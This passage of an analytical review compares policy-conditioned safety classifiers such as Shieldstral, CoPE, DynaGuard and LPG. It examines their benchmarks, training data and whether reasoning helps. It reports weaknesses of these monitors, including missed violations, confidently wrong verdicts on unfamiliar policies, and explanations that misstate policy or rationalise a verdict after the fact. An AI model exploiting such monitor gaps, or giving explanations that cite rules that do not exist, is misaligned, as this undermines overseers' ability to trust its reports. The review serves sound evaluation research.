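| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 77.6 |
| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 86.1 |

The zero in the first row makes the gain from training look larger than it was, because Calvi and colleagues started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and never answered "yes". Mistral's instruction-tuned version of the same model would have been a fairer starting point, but the table leaves it out.

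F1 is also misleading here. The untrained model always answered "no" and was right on 37.8% of the examples, so the correct answer is "yes" for about 62%. Always answering "yes" would therefore give an accuracy of about 62% and an F1 of about 77%. The model trained on public data had about the same accuracy (62.7%) and a much lower F1 (61.1%). Its high precision shows that it had learned to tell the categories apart to some extent, but it answered "yes" far too rarely.

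The generated data more than doubled recall, but they also made the model wrongly flag about half of the texts that violated only the neighbouring category, which is the mistake the data were meant to prevent.

Merging brought that down to about one in eight. The merged model blends the weights of separately trained copies, with 60% from the model trained on all the data, 30% from the one trained on public data, and 10% from the instruction-tuned model. The first model flagged too much and the second too little, so part of the improvement may just come from balancing them. Raising the first model's threshold might have produced some of the same improvement. Merging also recovered most of the small loss on familiar harms. F1 on Aegis fell from 88.5% with public data to 87.1% with generated data, then rose to 88.0% in the merged model.

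### How hard Shieldstral's test is

On the final test set, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. This is a strong result, because Shieldstral is less than a sixth of the size and answers with a single word. The test measures more than general harm detection, because it includes harmful text that falls just outside the policy, and a model that flags anything harmful would get that text wrong every time.

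But the categories aren't very new. Calvi and colleagues say that only ten of the twelve top-level classes have a counterpart in training, but their own comparison includes one for all twelve, with drug crimes falling under criminal activity. The narrow categories differ from the training categories mainly in their names and boundaries. None of them forbids something most people would consider harmless, as a bank's rule against recommending shares does.

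ShieldGemma-9B's results support this reading. It missed more than a third of the violations on FinancialRisk, but here it scores higher than Shieldstral on cybercrime (97.2% against 95.4%), political harm (93.0% against 90.6%) and harm to health (91.6% against 85.1%). If an older classifier can do this well without Shieldstral's training, a high score on these classes is weak evidence that the training taught Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar policies. ShieldGemma scores well below Shieldstral on sexual abuse (72.9% against 85.7%).

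Shieldstral's developers also built the test, so their idea of what a category means may have influenced both the training data and the test. On "group attacks", Shieldstral scores 93.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard scores 65.0%, which is about what a model would get by flagging both texts in every pair. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard scores at least 90% on each of the category's two subcategories, hate speech and discrimination. It evidently recognises the content but draws the boundary of the broader category differently. Shieldstral may be better at interpreting the question, or it may have learned from its training data where Mistral's developers draw that boundary. To settle this, an outside group would have to write the questions and labels.

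### Contradictory policies in CoPE

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained *CoPE* with whole policies in the prompt and made those policies contradict one another. CoPE is a nine-billion-parameter classifier from the company Zentropi, based on Google's Gemma 2. It reads a policy and a text and answers 0 or 1.

The researchers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They then wrote four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they made three to five further versions of every policy by removing a single definition or subcategory, such as one protected group in a hate-speech policy. They applied all the policies for an area, up to about 25, to the same texts. One policy might ban any slight against a long list of groups, while another bans only violent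 threats against a few. A model that has learned only a general sense of hate speech will fail on many of these examples.

This works only if each policy has one right answer for each text. If a policy is vague, the model can fall back on its general sense of what is offensive, and training will reward it for doing so. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore developed a procedure they call Binocular Labeling to find vague wording:

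1. A person drafts a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review only the texts on which the two sets of labels disagree, then clarify the policy.
4. The process repeats until the labels from the two versions agree with an F1 above 0.9.

The procedure saves a lot of labelling, but agreement between the two versions shows only that one AI system interprets them the same way. If SafetyKit misreads both in the same way, nobody reviews the text, and the error goes into CoPE's training data. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among people, which the procedure doesn't measure.

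The researchers held back some of the texts and some of the policy variants for the test. The table gives F1 in per cent for the five areas with published tables. Dashes mark policies outside a classifier's taxonomy, for which the researchers omitted results.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
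| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, outside data) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

CoPE beats the two older classifiers by 11 to 17 points on the researchers' own hate-speech test, but by only one or two on Ethos, a dataset that other researchers made. Ethos probably uses a fairly conventional definition of hate speech, so a classifier can do well on it without following a new policy. The researchers' own test requires following several different policies, but it isn't independent, because its labels come from the same process as CoPE's training data.

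GPT-4o's result on harassment suggests that the labelling process matters. The model had no false positives but caught only 17% of violations, so it applied the policy much more narrowly than the labels required. CoPE caught 78%. It may have understood the policy text better, or it may have learned the labellers' interpretation from other harassment policies. The researchers aren't sure whether the low scores come from inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

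Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on both very permissive and very strict policies can apply any policy in between. The results reasonably support that claim within the seven areas, but they don't show transfer to an eighth, such as financial advice or cheating in games. Training CoPE on six areas and testing it on the seventh would have been an easy test of such transfer. The comparison also lacks the generic version of Gemma 2, so it is unclear how much the contradictory examples improved the model.

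### Synthetic rules in DynaGuard

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) varied the subject of the policies much more widely, and its classifier is meant to cover business rules as well as harms. The paper cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, an error that ordinary lists of harms don't include.

Researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models. A program combined the rules into policies, usually of a few rules each, and a language model reworded them, producing 40,000 different policies. For each policy, language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot obeyed or broke it. In some conversations, the user tried to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

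GPT-4o labelled these conversations one rule at a time, because Hoover and colleagues found that general-purpose models judge best that way. DynaGuard learns from these labels to judge the whole policy at once, which is a harder task. On 743 difficult examples, human labels agreed well with the automatic ones (0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). DynaGuard was trained on 40,000 of the synthetic examples and 40,000 from public safety datasets, followed by reinforcement learning on 11,000 from the same mixture.

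The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training policies. The researchers designed it with industry partners, combining 12 kinds of business impact with 16 ways a model might fail. They wrote a short description of each conversation by hand, and a language model then filled in the dialogue. The subjects of its rules make DynaBench a harder test of unfamiliar rules than the CoPE and Shieldstral test sets. For example, one rule limits replies to three sentences.

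Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of only 13.1% on this benchmark. Hoover and colleagues had to present each policy to it as a custom harm category called "Policy Violations". A classifier trained to detect harm is unlikely to flag a response for having a fourth sentence, so the score mostly reflects how much these rules differ from its training. DynaGuard-8B did better than GPT-4o-mini, according to its developers.

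DynaGuard-4B was trained on 40,000 policies, but it lost its lead over the generic Qwen3-4B when Li and colleagues shuffled and deleted rules. A likely reason is that each training conversation was written for its own policy, so the model could often guess the label without using the policy in the prompt. For example, if a user keeps pressing for an exception and the chatbot gives in, the chatbot has probably broken some rule. Training on the same conversation with that rule removed would have made this guess unreliable. PolicyShiftGuard is trained on the same images under opposing policies, and SingGuard uses counterfactual labels for a similar purpose. The number of policies in a training set is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has learned to follow them.

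### Which comparisons are independent

Developers ran nearly all the tests in this section on their own methods. For APT, Liu and colleagues used several datasets from other groups, including Do-Not-Answer, MedSafetyBench and AIR-BENCH, but the main evidence comes from FinancialRisk, which their own research group created. Shieldstral's main test of adaptability, most of CoPE's tests, and DynaBench also come from the methods' developers.

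When researchers use their own test, there is a risk that the same people decide what the rules mean in both training and the test. The result can still be correct, and sometimes there is no alternative. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that most public datasets come without the instructions that the labellers followed, so nobody can give a classifier the policy behind the labels.

Outside researchers have tested two of these classifiers on other policies and got weaker results. DynaGuard beat gpt-oss-safeguard on only two of the four rules that Fatehkia and colleagues tried, and Shieldstral did worse than its generic counterpart on Bluesky posts. The Bluesky result suggests that Shieldstral's 91.3% may not carry over to a real platform's rules.

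## Whether the classifier needs to reason before it answers

Shieldstral answers in one word, yet on its developers' test it came within three points of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which writes out its reasoning first. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models apply newly written policies, but also that the time and computing power it takes make it difficult to check all of a platform's content. If one-word answers work as well, an operator can check far more content for the same money.

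### Why reasoning might help

A classifier that answers immediately has to find the relevant rule, apply its definitions and check for exceptions in one pass through its layers. Writing out its reasoning first lets it take these steps one at a time, because each new word can draw on the words before it.

Suppose a brokerage forbids its chatbot to advise on buying shares, but lets it quote the firm's published ratings if it gives their date. The chatbot writes, "Our analysts rate this share a buy." A classifier that reasons before it answers can identify this as advice, find the exception for ratings, and then detect that the date is missing. If it stopped at the exception, it would wrongly allow the message.

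Reasoning can also make a classifier apply the general notion of harm it learned in training instead of the policy it was given. Hoover and colleagues ran GuardReasoner-8B, a classifier trained to reason about ordinary harms, with and without its written reasoning. Reasoning raised its average F1 on six safety benchmarks from 75.1% to 81.5%, but lowered its F1 on DynaBench, where many rules concern business rather than harm, from 51.1% to 22.0%. Even 51.1% is a poor score, since flagging every conversation would score about 50% or more.

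### DynaGuard with and without reasoning

DynaGuard can give its verdict with or without reasoning first. A third of its supervised training examples include written reasoning before the verdict, and the rest contain only the verdict. A marker at the start of the output selects the mode, so researchers can compare the two modes on the same model and test.

The 8B version reached an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench with reasoning and 72.5% without. Its average over all seven benchmarks was 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% without. Writing out its reasoning before answering therefore helped this model only a little, and less on DynaBench's unfamiliar rules than on most of the familiar harms. However, training on reasoning examples may have improved the model's accuracy even when it answers directly, and the comparison doesn't test how well it would do without that training.

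Hoover and colleagues tested this separately by training Qwen3-4B on DynaBench data alone. Trained only on verdicts, the model scored 75.9% on DynaBench and 53.2% on WildGuard, a public dataset of ordinary harms. Adding reasoning examples and reinforcement learning left the DynaBench score almost unchanged at 75.4%, but raised the score on WildGuard, which is less like the training data, to 68.0%. This is some of the better evidence that reasoning helps transfer, though the reinforcement learning may account for part of the gain.

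### Reasoning without words in LPG

Li and colleagues designed LPG to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. They divide the task into three stages. For example, a recruitment chatbot's third rule might forbid screening applicants by sex. A manager might then ask it, "for a play set in 1955", to explain which of five real applicants to reject for being women.

1. Intent analysis looks for the real purpose of the request. Here the manager wants to screen real applicants, and the play is a pretext.
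2. Policy analysis picks out the rules that might apply and checks each one. Rule 3 applies.
3. The verdict names the violated rule: "unsafe, policy 3".

LPG writes only the verdict. For the first two stages, it takes the hidden state h from its top layer (the list of numbers from which it would normally choose the next word) and feeds it back in as the next input:

e_(t+1) = Proj(h_t)

Proj is a small network that converts the hidden state into the format of an input word. LPG does this ten times, four for intent and six for policy, without choosing any words.

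Training has to make the hidden steps carry useful information. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes out the full reasoning for every training example. LPG learns to match its internal state at the start of the verdict to the state it would have after the written reasoning. It also learns to reconstruct a summary of each stage from the hidden steps. Removing the matching lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by nearly 20 points, more than removing any other source of guidance for the hidden steps.

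The table gives the main results. "Altered DynaBench" is the version with shuffled and deleted rules.

| Model | GuardSet-X, accuracy | Altered DynaBench, accuracy | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 49.4 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 77.3 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 8.38 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 66.3 | 0.23 |
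| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 1.30 |
| LPG-4B | 96.9 | 72.2 | 84.5 | 77.9 | 0.75 |

LPG is about eleven times as fast as Qwen3-4B with thinking, and much more accurate. But about half of LPG's 40,000 training records come from the training portions of GuardSet-X and DynaBench, the same two benchmarks used to test it. DynaGuard also trained on DynaBench but, according to its published recipe, not on GuardSet-X. LPG leads DynaGuard-8B by 15 points on GuardSet-X and by less than half a point on the altered DynaBench, so nearly all of its lead comes from the benchmark that only LPG had trained on.

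On benchmarks outside its training mixture, LPG scored an F1 of 96.4% on HarmBench and 84.1% on WildGuardTest, compared with 86.3% and 81.1% for DynaGuard-4B. HarmBench is a collection of harmful behaviours, so a classifier that flags readily will do well on it. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests classifiers on agent logs, the two models' scores differed by less than a point. These results provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps, because Li and colleagues included neither Qwen3-4B with thinking nor a version of LPG without its hidden steps.

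On the altered DynaBench, versions with the same base model and training data reached 68.1% accuracy with no hidden steps, 72.2% with ten, and 73.1% with written reasoning, which took nearly five times as long as the ten steps. If the altered test is the same size as the original, the version with ten hidden steps classified about 22 more conversations correctly than the version with none, and written reasoning added about five more. Some intermediate computation therefore probably helps, and ten hidden steps seem to provide most of the benefit, at least for rules similar to those in training.

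Li and colleagues ran each model repeatedly on the same 200 examples and got almost the same accuracy each time, which they argue shows that their rankings are stable. Those runs differed only because of randomness in each model's output. A different sample of conversations could change the results much more.

### More reasoning or just more flags

Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's F1 on the altered DynaBench from 26.9% to 55.1%, but its accuracy by only two points. The published figures imply that, per 100 conversations, the model caught about 15 more violations with thinking and raised about 13 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging a violation might have had much the same effect in much less time.

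The gain on the original DynaBench looks more genuine. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 67.4%, and the model caught about 12 more violations per 100 conversations while raising only two more false alarms. Thinking also made Qwen3-4B more likely to drop its verdict when the violated rule was removed, and less likely to change it when the rules were reordered. A lower threshold alone probably wouldn't produce both effects.

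The same problem affects the results that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *YuFeng-XGuard* for Alibaba's classifier of that name. They tested the classifier on rules added for an online shop and on policies that widened or narrowed an existing category.

| Model | Added rules, F1 | Changed scope, precision | Changed scope, recall | Changed scope, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
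| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Thinking before answering raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on policies with changed scope from 0.07 to 0.71. Its precision hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from flagging almost everything instead of almost nothing. The precision figures suggest that about half the examples are violations, in which case flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.67.

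On the added rules, thinking raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.92 and precision stayed near 1, so the improvement there is real. YuFeng-XGuard did almost as well without reasoning first. Training can apparently replace reasoning for rules like these, but the test closely matches the training, because Lin and colleagues generated training policies by adding categories and by widening or narrowing existing ones, and their two tests use the same kinds of change.

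### Fast and slow modes in one classifier

YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in its first token, which is a category code. That token's probability serves as a confidence score, and operators can set a different threshold for each category. The model can then write an explanation, which can't affect the verdict because it comes afterwards.

Lin and colleagues also tested having the classifier explain before it gives its verdict. They trained a model on two million examples and compared the two orders on eight groups of benchmarks. Explaining first lowered F1 in all eight, by up to 2.3 points. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, explaining first raised F1 in six of the eight, by up to 2.9 points. So a classifier may need to learn how to use its reasoning before it benefits from it. These benchmarks cover familiar harms, and Lin and colleagues didn't report the same comparison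 on their two tests of new policies.

*SingGuard* describes a classifier for text and images with three modes. The fast mode gives a verdict and the violated rule. The slow mode gives a provisional verdict, goes through the policy rule by rule, and then gives a final verdict. The hybrid mode begins with "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence by comparing the probabilities of those two words, as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no". It stops if the confidence reaches a set threshold and otherwise continues as in the slow mode. Ant Group tested all three modes on 2,000 examples, each with its own policy. In a quarter of them, the policy permits something that the default rules forbid, and in another quarter it forbids something they permit.

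| Mode | Overall accuracy | Newly permitted | Newly forbidden | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 72.0% | 68.0% | 54.2% | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 73.8% | 71.1% | 56.3% | 0.67 |
| Slow | 74.2% | 72.2% | 57.0% | 7.28 |

Slow reasoning helped most where the policy departed from the default rules, but it added only 2.2 points overall compared with the fast mode. Even with slow reasoning, the classifier still missed 43% of newly forbidden content. The fast mode was already seven points ahead of the generic Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 64.7%.

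The hybrid mode achieved most of the gain from reasoning with less than 4% of the extra time. If the timings come from this test, the mode probably reasoned in writing on no more than about 9% of the examples. However, it stops whenever it is confident, and a classifier may be confidently wrong when a policy contradicts its training. *SingGuard* lists poorly calibrated confidence on unfamiliar data among the system's limitations.

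Another Ant Group technique checks many rules in a single pass without written reasoning. When the model judges each rule, it can use the message but none of the other rules. The developers found that judging rules separately was more reliable than judging them together, which fits gpt-oss-safeguard's results on SafePyramid. But if an exception to one rule appears in another, as with the brokerage's dated ratings, the model can't connect them unless the operator puts both in the same block.

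### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner, a slower reasoning model, reviews. The review sometimes runs in the background, but for image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

Even with this selection, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. The company tends to use more early in a launch, while its policies are strictest. It hasn't published how much this reasoning improves accuracy.

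The first classifier needs high recall because the second model never receives what the first one misses. If the first catches 95% of violations and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. This arrangement suits biology and self-harm, for which OpenAI already has classifiers. A gaming forum with a new rule against cheating tools may have no small classifier to pick out the relevant posts. It could use a fast policy-conditioned classifier with a low threshold, but that classifier would then have to apply the unfamiliar policy itself.

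### Written reasoning as a record

Even if reasoning adds little accuracy, an operator may want it as a record of each decision. OpenAI suggests that developers review the reasoning to understand how gpt-oss-safeguard reaches its decisions. But OpenAI's technical report warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy. A moderator who relied on the reasoning when handling an appeal could defend the removal of a post by citing a clause that doesn't exist.

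An example from Lin and colleagues shows a milder form of this problem. An online shop's policy bans goods including "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for marketing points for a trap that can catch weasels. YuFeng-XGuard flags the request, which seems right. But its explanation refers to wildlife protection laws in "many jurisdictions" and to local licensing, and the rule mentions neither. An auditor might conclude that the trap would be allowed wherever it is legal.

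A classifier's reasoning can also be faithful to the policy without having caused the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard gives its explanation after its verdict. SingGuard's slow mode starts with a provisional verdict, and its developers warn that the reasoning that follows may simply rationalise it. They tried to prevent this by rewarding the final answer during reinforcement learning and excluding the first word from the update. LPG's teacher model also had the correct verdict before it wrote its reasoning, so its examples show how to justify an answer, which may differ from how to find one.

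An operator can't read LPG's hidden steps, but can check the rule named in its verdict by deleting that rule and running the message again. Li and colleagues measured only whether LPG's verdicts were correct, so it is unclear how often LPG names the right rule. A "safe" verdict names no rule, which makes missed violations hard to trace. SingGuard's slow mode is more useful for tracing them because it has to give a judgment on every rule.

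A classifier's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the classifier reached its verdict. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard explain which instructions another model's replies had broken, then let that model try again. The share of instructions the model followed rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. To help the model, the explanations only had to identify the errors correctly.

### The comparison that would settle it

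The comparison of LPG with no reasoning, hidden steps and written reasoning comes closest to settling the dispute, but it used rules of a kind that the model had trained on. A better experiment would start from one base model and train four versions on the same examples, with the same amount of reinforcement learning:

- one that gives only a verdict;
- one that gives a verdict and then an explanation;
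- one that takes hidden steps before its verdict;
- one that reasons in writing before its verdict.

The second and fourth versions would learn from the same explanations, but only the fourth could use them to reach its verdict. The difference in the two versions' performance would therefore measure how much reasoning helps when the classifier is in use.

People outside the project would write the test policies after training had ended. Some policies would cover familiar harms and others unfamiliar subjects. Both groups would include policies with and without exceptions, as well as policy-flip pairs. The researchers would set each version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, so that a stricter model wouldn't appear to follow policies better. If the fourth version's lead over the second grew as the policies became less familiar, reasoning would matter specifically for transfer. If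 the lead stayed at a point or two however unfamiliar the policies were, most operators could do without reasoning.

An operator would also want to compare models that take the same time to answer, since the time used for reasoning could go toward running a larger model instead. On the rules Lin and colleagues added, Qwen3-8B with thinking scored 0.92 and Qwen3-32B without it scored 0.81, but the smaller model may well have taken longer to answer.
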